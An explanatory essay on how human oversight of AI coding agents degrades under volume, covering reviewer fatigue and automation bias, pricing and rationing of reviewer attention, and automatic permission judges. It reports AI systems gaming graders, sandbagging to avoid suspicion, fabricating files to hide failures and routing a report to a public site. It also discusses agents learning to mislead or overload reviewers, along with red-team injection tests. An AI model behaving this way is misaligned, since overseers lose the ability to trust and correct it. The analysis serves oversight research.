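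Senders can also do more of the checking themselves. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. This spares maintainers most of the false alarms, but the checking can quickly pile up for senders, as Anthropic's backlog shows.

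A large company can buy more capacity. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). The number of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Outages that month hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, which suggests that organisations rushing to install fixes may be breaking their own systems.

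## How human review wears out under load

Bank of America could bring in 1,000 contractors when its queue grew, but most reviewers have only their own working day. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for checking and needs two minutes per item to do it carefully. She can check 180 items. If 1,000 arrive and she looks at all of them, she can spend only about 22 seconds on each.

### Queue arithmetic

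*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on fields where a wrong AI output can be very costly, gives the general condition. Careful review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

V is the number of outputs that someone must review in a given period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. In the example, V × L is 2,000 minutes and C is 360, so one day's items would take more than five days to review. Training, tools and hiring can raise C, but probably not as fast as AI output can grow. Fatigue lowers C, so an overloaded reviewer may manage fewer than 180 careful reviews.

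Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. If each review took two minutes, the difference over 1,000 cases would be more than three hours of a reviewer's time.

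Waiting times grow well before the reviewer reaches her limit. At two minutes an item she can handle 30 an hour, and the simple formula for shared queues gives these averages:

| Arrivals per hour | Time from submission to verdict | Items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 1 hour | 29 |

The reviewer can easily shorten these delays by spending one minute on each item instead of two. She can then handle 60 items an hour, and with 29 arriving each hour, the average time to a verdict falls from an hour to about two minutes. The people waiting notice the improvement at once, but the mistakes she misses may take months to come to light, so a short queue can hide oversight saturation.

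Counting the errors that reviewers catch can also mislead. If reviewers check V outputs, a share p of which contain an error, and detect a share d of those errors, they catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error. A reviewer who checks 180 outputs and detects 90% of the errors catches about eight and misses one. If she rushes through 1,000 and detects half, she catches 25 and misses 25. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions respond only to the errors they observe, so a manager who sees three times as many catches might conclude that review has improved.

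### Bias, fatigue and loss of skill

Reviewers miss errors even when they have enough time. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect a rested expert on the first item they review. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related bias called *anchoring*, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For example, a developer who has just read that an agent "fixed the payment form" starts reading the code with that conclusion in mind.

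Approval fatigue builds up over a series of requests, and rest should relieve it. Mitchell and colleagues link it to habit. People make routine decisions quickly and automatically, and do not easily switch to slower, more careful reasoning mid-task. A reviewer who has just seen forty harmless requests is therefore poorly prepared to notice a dangerous one.

Reviewers lose skill more slowly than they tire, but a night's sleep does not restore it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to take over when it fails. A developer who has not written database code for a year may read an agent's database change with full attention and still miss what is wrong.

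Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill need different tests. An error planted at the start of a session can reveal automation bias, and one planted later can reveal fatigue. Detecting a loss of skill would require testing the same reviewers months apart, when they are rested. Shorter shifts would help only with fatigue.

### A dangerous command in every session

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the items that reviewers see and measuring how many they catch. Anthropic did something similar before it made its automated check the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a prepared environment and answer its permission prompts. The testers knew only that this was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not what the evaluation measured.

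Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the command never ran. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with the automated check's verdicts on the same commands. Its published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
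|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they did worst where a second opinion would have been most useful. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that a person and a program may miss the same commands.

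Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't explain most of the failure. Automation bias may explain some of it, and some testers may not have understood the command or cared about the outcome.

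Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the fiftieth sooner. Unless Anthropic assigned the timing at random, part of the decline could reflect which testers got that far.

The task was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer whose database holds customers' payments has a reason to read the commands. But knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful than usual. Each session included only one dangerous command, but such commands are probably even rarer in ordinary work, which could make people less watchful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often working developers catch dangerous commands, and it could be too high or too low.

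Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. The automated check lets its agents run for hours without interruption, and the company reports that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes for review. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what a user wanted. It wrote in the same post that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The August study compares the check with ordinary approval clicks, a lower standard than careful review.

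Records of real use show a difference in the same direction as the experiment, but a smaller one. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

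### Commands and plans

Users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests, compared with 39% of plans. The low rate for permission requests does not by itself show that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else will approve 99.9% of commands.

The 39% shows that the same product can get considered answers from its users. They see a plan before the agent has done the work, when changing course is easy, and they can read it without working out what a command does. A plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because she would rather keep the old payment form, so the gap between 3% and 39% reflects taste as well as attention.

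Many users avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some system commands without asking, and 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Approval rates exclude the requests that these users never saw.

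### How experienced developers oversee agents

The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* help explain why people take more trouble over plans. In July and August 2025, the researchers spoke to 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, and found four kinds of oversight work:

- setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it may never delete
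- planning the task together with the agent
- watching the agent as it works
- reviewing the result

The developers put a lot of effort into planning, hoping to have less to review later. They divided work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. They rarely watched an agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. The researchers think this was partly because small tasks finished quickly, a reason that may matter less now that agents can run for hours.

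Developers talked most about reviewing the agent's code. They said they understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and one spent a surprisingly long time on a change as small as a font size. Each correction also created more to read, since an agent asked to fix one problem might change other parts of the code. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code worked. Others took four kinds of shortcut.

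Some developers assumed that if the plan looked right, the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although several added that this depended on the quality of the tests. Many skimmed function names or the agent's summary for anything odd. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

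That developer read all the code but lacked the experience to judge it, so the time spent on review would have looked reassuring.

The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that is too fast and complex to follow completely. Each makes sense under some conditions. A good test suite may well find more errors than a tired reader, and a plan is useful if someone checks that the agent kept to it. Together, though, the shortcuts make review depend heavily on material the agent produces, including its plans, summaries and sometimes its tests.

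Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, and all were experienced users, mostly at well-funded firms. The interviews show what such users do but not how many errors they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study that comes closer to measuring this, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed defects that caused no visible failure, yet felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the problem.

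### Whether oversight wears away the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond fatigue and that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, people who rely on agents get less practice at gathering evidence, considering alternatives and doubting what they read, the abilities that oversight requires. Beginners may never acquire them. The people responsible for catching an agent's mistakes would then become less able to do so just as the agent took on harder work.

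The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between parts of the brain. Writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent, and less brain activity while writing doesn't necessarily mean a lasting loss of ability.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the part about beginners. It surveyed 2,590 developers at a multinational software company about reviewing code. Of those asked about mentoring, 62% agreed that their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted writing, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "a pass through" between the reviewer's own comments and the author's language model. But developers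 split almost evenly over whether review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. Neither the survey nor the essay study tracked whether individual reviewers became worse at finding errors.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Claude Code's users have adapted, but many did so by turning the approval prompts off, which can make their work more comfortable without making it safer.

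Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. But reading an explanation also takes attention, and the explanation can be wrong, or readers can accept it too early. The developers who treated plans as records already had an explanation of what the agent would do, and used it as a reason not to look at the code.

### Backlogs in code review

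In most companies, a developer who wants to change shared code submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they take effect. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to study what happens to these requests when a firm adopts coding agents. They compared firms that adopted agents at different times with firms that had not yet done so.

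Agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of tasks firms completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks had not become noticeably larger either. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become a bottleneck.

Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that they have since extended the data to August 2026. A French trade article, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports that review time rose by 49% and requests for revision almost doubled.

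More comments and more revisions suggest that reviewers at these firms were still reading the code. The extra load caused delay, and delay at least is visible. The reviewers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed in July and August 2026 reported delay and shallower review together:

| Compared with before AI-assisted writing | Agreed or more often | Disagreed or less often |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
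| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |

Developers reported no clear change in how often pull requests lacked evidence of testing, and said descriptions were missing context less often than before. Most said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as whether a change solves the right problem, so some of the reduction in detail in reviews may be deliberate and sensible. The survey relies on people's memories, and only 9% of those invited took part, so developers with complaints about review may be overrepresented.

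Most people who used AI tools to help with review thought the tools made it better and faster, but users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users. Newman and colleagues suspect that overload leads people to try the tools, which would explain the difference without the tools making it harder to keep up.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) provides the best evidence against blaming agents for weaker code review. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

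The comparison may be imperfect, because developers in the other repositories could have used AI without leaving a trace there. It still weakens any argument that relies on how review has changed over time, including what developers remember in a survey. Chen and Stratton also used a comparison group and did find an effect of agents, though on different measures and in commercial firms. Reviewers at a company may have to deal with each request eventually, while those elsewhere may be freer to approve changes with little scrutiny.

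Companies that sell tools for measuring or reviewing code report larger effects. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites figures from one of them, Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Median review duration rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani cautions that such vendors have an interest in the problem. Newman and colleagues found no clear change in how often a pull request was merged before someone who wanted to review it could, but their measure excludes pull requests that nobody wanted to review.

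*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers, also sponsored by a review-tool vendor. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones.

### Could an agent learn to overload its reviewers?

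Most of this load comes from people's own incentives. The developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed blamed managers who expected more output, coworkers who submitted code they had not read, and targets such as merging three pull requests a week. One said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Another worry is that an AI system might overload or steer its reviewers to escape scrutiny. In a weaker version of this worry, the system doesn't need to intend to escape scrutiny, because training reinforces whatever gets past reviewers, including work that passes because they are tired or misled. This version assumes that passing review raises the system's reward, that the system can influence what reviewers see, and that training reinforces the kinds of influence that weaken scrutiny.

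The premise about reward holds when training uses people's responses or ratings, but not when it uses only automatic tests. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. But it is unclear how often training counts a click on a permission prompt as a success.

There is much better evidence that agents influence what reviewers see. A coding agent writes the code, the plan and the summary, and largely determines how much there is to read. In the interviews, developers often relied on the plan or summary instead of the code. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision, but human reviewers usually see them.

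The premise about reinforcement is the weakest, and there is better evidence for steering than for saturation. Composer's delaying questions are an example of steering. So are the convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues measured, although flaws in the training limit what they show. The longer answers in the length experiment came from a reward that favoured length, not from tired reviewers. In none of these cases did an agent learn to produce more because overloaded people approve more.

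Tired reviewers can damage a training signal even if the agent did nothing to tire them. Suppose users approve 97% of safe commands throughout a session, and approve dangerous ones as often as Anthropic's testers did, which was 83% of the time early in the session and 95% after 50 prompts. A safe command is then 14 percentage points more likely to pass than a dangerous one early on, but only two points more likely after 50 prompts. If approval were the reward, training on those later answers would barely favour safe commands. The example combines data from real users and paid testers, so the exact numbers mean little.

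Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this could become a feedback loop in which tired people approve fluent, confident summaries, training produces more such summaries, and the next reviewers have even less reason to look closely. Each step is plausible. The loop also undermines the hope that training on human preferences will eventually make oversight unnecessary, since those preferences may come from the same tired people.

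Training would teach an agent to *cause* the fatigue only if the agent also benefited from it, and that benefit is probably small. Suppose one session in a hundred contains a bad action that would earn reward if it passed, and fatigue raises its chance of passing from 83% to 95%. Averaged over all sessions, the gain is 0.12 percentage points. Constant interruptions may annoy users enough that poor ratings outweigh this gain. If the reviewer is still tired in the next session, another company's agent may benefit instead. A misleading summary, by contrast, can earn reward in the same review it was written for, so training is more likely to teach agents to mislead reviewers than to tire them. Selection among successive versions of an agent could reward slower effects, as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, but nobody has shown this with human reviewers.

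The stronger worry is that an agent recognises when people are overseeing it and sets out to avoid them. Models have some of the abilities this would take. Late versions of o3 changed their behaviour according to what they believed a grader rewarded, and Claude Mythos once gave a worse answer than it could have to avoid suspicion. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which agents hid their failures, for instance by fabricating files. These cases involve deceiving or avoiding an overseer, which is different from wearing one out.

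In its earlier post, Anthropic says that the harmful actions in its internal log came from agents that were too eager to finish a task, and that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice at the time. This is evidence against the stronger worry, but it is a company's account of its own models, and an agent that avoided notice would be less likely to appear in such a log.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest a way to check whether an agent adapts to tired reviewers, though they have not tried it. A company would track whether the agent's output becomes longer, denser or more confident as a user shows signs of fatigue. If the agent writes just as much for a fresh reviewer, the overload is more likely to be a by-product than an adaptation to fatigue. A change in style would still need careful interpretation, because the agent might be following instructions from a tired user who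 asked for shorter summaries.

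## Rationing, pricing or replacing human judgement

Reviewers need protection from excess output whether agents produce it by accident or learn to exploit it. A company can charge for reviewers' time, limit how much of it anyone may use, or have a program do the reviewing. Ideally, the measure it chooses removes the incentive to win careless approval, or at least protects reviewers' time. It may instead move the competition to something the new rule doesn't cover.

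| Response | Incentive to win careless approval | Reviewer's time | Where competition may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for each review | Weaker, because each attempt has a cost | Safer if the price is high enough | Guessing instead of asking |
| Set a quota | Unchanged | Safe up to the limit | Larger requests, more senders |
| Review a random sample | Gone if the penalty for a caught fault is large enough | Safe | Working out which items someone will check |
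| Ask for fewer, larger decisions | Unchanged | Safer if people read each one | The wording of the plan |
| Use an automatic judge | Gone for the person, but present for the judge | Mostly free | The judge's weaknesses |

### What a review is worth

To set a price, a company needs to know what a review is worth:

value of a review = chance of an error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided.

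Suppose a wrong database change would cost the owner of the payment form $10,000, and a two-minute review takes $3 worth of the developer's time. Suppose also that the developer catches errors at the same rates as Anthropic's paid testers, 17% early in a session and 5% late in one.

| Chance of an error | Value at a 17% catch rate | Value at a 5% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $34 | $10 |
| 0.01% | $0.17 | $0.05 |

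If each review costs $3, the developer should review the risky change and skip the routine one. A review is worth its cost only when the chance of an error is above about 0.18% if she is fresh, or about 0.6% if she is tired, so she should see fewer requests as the session goes on.

The $3 price leaves out how each review lowers the reviewer's catch rate on later requests. Suppose her catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, or 0.24 percentage points per request. If ten requests with a 2% chance of error are still to come, one extra review now reduces the value of reviewing those ten by 10 × 0.0024 × 0.02 × $10,000, or $4.80. The full price is then $7.80. Reviewing a request with a 0.3% chance of error is worth $5.10, which would justify a review at $3 but not at $7.80. Fatigue may not explain all of the testers' decline, so the surcharge could be smaller.

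### Charging agents for attention

A review also delays everyone else who is waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* puts a price on that delay. In its model, each agent lacks one piece of information, which it can look for in existing records or request from the person all the agents share. The price of sharing her between two tasks is their expected cost with one person minus their expected cost if each had its own. When both agents can only wait for her answer, this comes to

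price = the smaller of the two delay costs / the chance that she is available in a given period.

Suppose two tasks each have a question for a reviewer who is available half the time, and each period of delay loses 4 units of value on one task and 1 on the other. She answers the question from the more urgent task first, so the other task waits two extra periods on average. That wait loses 2 units, which is the price of going first.

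In simulations, a controller that used these prices had costs 2.3% lower with four tasks and 12.1% lower with 48 than one that ignored the delay to other tasks. The researchers also had language models choose suppliers in groups of four tasks. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the controller without these prices sent her all four questions. With the prices, the agents searched more and asked three questions on average, which cut costs by 11%, though results varied widely across the ten groups.

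Asking fewer questions isn't always better. An agent with other work to do can sensibly ask early and carry on while it waits, but one with nothing else to do may be better off searching for the answer first.

One program controls all the agents in this model, so they have no reason to compete. If the agents came from rival companies, the reviewer's employer would have to set the price and charge it to whoever trains or runs each agent. Otherwise, when one company's agent saved her time, most of the benefit would go to the other companies.

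Developers can also put the price into training. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to answer ambiguous questions with the reward

accuracy − α × clarifying questions − β × words in the answer.

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, and the assistant can see α and β, the penalties for each question and each word. It asked for clarification in 54.8% of conversations when questions carried no penalty, 42.7% when the penalty was 2 points and 18.3% when it was 20. As the penalty per word rose from 0.1 to 5, the share of answers that covered several interpretations fell from 28.9% to 9.5%. The word penalty in effect accounts for reading time, which a reward based on approval leaves out. A language model played the user, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users would find the shorter answers easier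 to check.

Telling a model the price of asking a question without training it to respond to that price is less reliable. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as questions became more expensive (its rate rose from 23.6% to 49.6%), though its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, asked less often.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) found a similar problem in six small models that diagnosed a simulated robot's mistakes. A correct repair cost 1 unit, a wrong one cost 11 in total, and a scripted person answered questions correctly 80% of the time. At a price of 3 per question, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 82% at a price of 1 and falls to 24% at a price of 6. At a price of 10, the robot should never ask. None of the models adjusted its questions sensibly to the price. Pathak and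 Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence.

### When agents ask too little

Charging an agent for asking questions can backfire if training doesn't also penalise it for its mistakes. Suppose an answer from the developer would remove a 2% chance of the $10,000 loss, which makes the answer worth $200. If most such losses are discovered long after the session, training might penalise the agent for only one in a hundred. Asking would then save the agent an average of $2 in penalties but cost it $3, so training would favour guessing.

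Agents may guess too much even when asking carries no penalty. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 coding and database tasks and gave agents a way to ask for them. Leading models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. Trinh and colleagues blame benchmarks on which a lucky guess scores as well as an answer the agent confirmed.

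They then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a bonus for the share of missing facts it found. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a one in four chance of being useful. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with coding. Penalizing wasted questions can therefore work if useful ones are rewarded.

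*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that learn when to call on outside computation. It warns that when training compares each attempt with the average of its group, a very large penalty for using outside help can push a successful attempt below that average, and training then discourages it.

### Quotas and samples

Prices and quotas are closely related. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, shows that a fixed penalty per consultation is a relaxed version of a limit on total consultation costs. With a price, the number of requests can rise on a day when many of them matter, whereas a quota caps the number and may admit trivial requests on a quiet day but turn away urgent ones on a busy day.

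*PACT* (2026) combines rationing and pricing in a robot assistant that has a daily budget of questions. During training, the robot receives only the standard penalty for asking when a question is unnecessary, but loses a full point when it fails to ask a necessary one. The budget limits how often the robot interrupts the person, and the full-point penalty discourages it from staying silent to save questions.

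Quotas don't remove the incentive to win approval, so senders look for ways around them. Co-authors can take turns submitting papers under arXiv's monthly limit, and an agent limited to ten requests a day could put forty changes in each. A quota in minutes of reading time would be harder to evade, but someone would have to estimate how long each request takes to read.

Sampling preserves the time available for each checked item without limiting output. Suppose the reviewer can carefully check 180 of the day's 1,000 items and detects 90% of the errors in them. If she picks the 180 at random, she catches about 16% of all errors (0.18 × 0.9). Rushing through all 1,000 catches more only if she still detects more than 16% of errors at that speed. The paid testers detected just over 16% early in a session and well under that later.

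A random sample also gives the company an unbiased estimate of the error rate, and it can remove the incentive to submit faulty work. If a faulty item earns one point when it passes and has a 16% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than about five points for faulty work to lose points on average. This deterrent fails if the system can predict which items someone will check, and late versions of o3 changed their behaviour according to what they believed about their grader.

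### Choosing what to review by confidence

A company can also have people review only the cases an agent is likely to get wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. One audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the researchers counted any verdict below a set confidence level as sent to a human reviewer. They chose the level for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

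GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but to reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%, a difference of 36 of the 375 test cases. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right and one wrong verdict, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

Chatrath and colleagues warn that comparisons at a single target are noisy. Some systems report only a few confidence levels, so a small change in the target can send many more cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus needed almost twice as much review as the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, even though Qwen's confidence was the better guide to correctness.

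No clinicians reviewed the cases in this test, and the researchers instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, however many cases they had. GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify if reviewers were right less than 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5 would still qualify down to 67.7%. A system that needs less review therefore also depends less on reviewers being alert.

If a company using this method rewarded an agent for avoiding review, the agent could most easily earn the reward by stating higher confidence. The company would have to keep comparing stated confidence with actual results in cases that people check regardless of confidence.

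### Fewer but larger decisions

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject single commands, which suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. In an hour, a developer could answer thirty requests at two minutes each or review four plans at fifteen minutes each.

Larger decisions also make each mistake more serious, because if a reviewer approves a bad plan, every later step may be wrong. A good plan helps only if the agent keeps to it, and some of the experienced developers in the interviews assumed it would. The agent also writes the plan, so a reassuring description can win approval just as a reassuring summary can. A reasonable division of labour would be for a person to judge the plan and a program to check each action against it.

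### Replacing the reviewer

The three main substitutes companies use for human verdicts are verifiable rewards, automatic permission checks and AI feedback. With *AI feedback*, a language model replaces the paid rater. Developers give it written principles or a grading guide, and its choices or scores either train a reward model or serve directly as the reward. Permission checks replace a person while the agent is working, not during training.

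These substitutes let a company reuse human judgement. For HiL-Bench, people wrote down 1,131 missing facts, and each task went through five or six rounds of human auditing. A language model could then judge any number of questions by whether each asked for one of those facts. But a mistake in the grading guide affects every verdict, as with the guide for social harmony in the Meta experiments on sycophancy. Mistakes in the detector used to penalise agreement similarly affect the penalty.

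Automatic judges can read material that people have no time for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Having independent judges read that evidence was one of the controls that could have caught most of the failures. However, a language model did the analysis, so it may have missed the same failures that such judges would miss.

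Accurately predicting failure doesn't guarantee a better result. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a test in which an AI critic interrupted an agent when the critic predicted failure, and the agent's success rate fell from 57% to 54%. Interrupting about as often without the critic's judgement produced a similar success rate, which suggests that the interruptions themselves caused most of the drop.

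### Anthropic's flagged sessions

The main evidence on automatic permission checks in real use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions. A grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7, the level of something like deleting rows from a live database. The rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with automatic checks. The automatic checks also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

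These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 24 along with many harmless ones. If they flagged 381 sessions in total with manual approval and 1,000 with automatic checks, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of a real advantage.

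The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users chose their own mode, which may have skewed it further. The grading model and the automatic check could also miss the same harms. The result is consistent with the experiment on paid testers, but it can't show how much harm the checks prevented.

### The judge as the new target

When an automatic judge approves or blocks an agent's actions, training can favour whatever the judge accepts, just as it can teach a model to please its grader. Anthropic reports that when the judge blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. In one internal case, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the judge blocked the attempt. Rewarding agents for getting past the judge could reinforce safer methods, but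 it could also reinforce unsafe ones that the judge doesn't detect. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the judge they use for safety out of the training reward.

Someone also has to test the judge. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The judge caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks matter most, because a company can easily train a judge to recognise examples it already has.

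Another outside group, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the check. But even without the check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so this test is better evidence that the models resist such attacks than that the check works.

People can do this checking on a sample, at a steady pace and with time to investigate. It is a better use of limited oversight capacity than approving every command, but it must continue as agents change. People have to notice when the judge, like any proxy they update, stops being a good guide.

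### What people still have to decide

Some decisions depend on facts or preferences that only people can supply. In one HiL-Bench example, one source gives administrators a special privilege and another denies it. A test can enforce either rule, but someone in the organisation has to say which one it wants. The developer faces the same kind of choice if a faster payment form would require keeping more customer data. A model could predict her preference, but that wouldn't give it the authority to decide for her customers.

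Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. If an agent deletes customers' payment records, somebody has to explain what happened, repair the damage and perhaps pay for it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. But if the person held responsible can't do the checking, she takes the blame for changes she doesn't control. Chatrath and colleagues cite research warning that mandatory oversight can create false assurance in this way. They also cite an analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone.

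The law will require human oversight in some areas. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to guard against automation bias. A coding agent that repairs a payment form would probably not count as high-risk, but systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness generally do.

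These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, took effect in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the law was still a proposal, lists Article 14 among the duties with new dates.

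The delay gives companies time to measure whether their reviewers catch errors under a normal workload. Regulators will eventually have to decide whether a person with 22 seconds per case can provide effective oversight.
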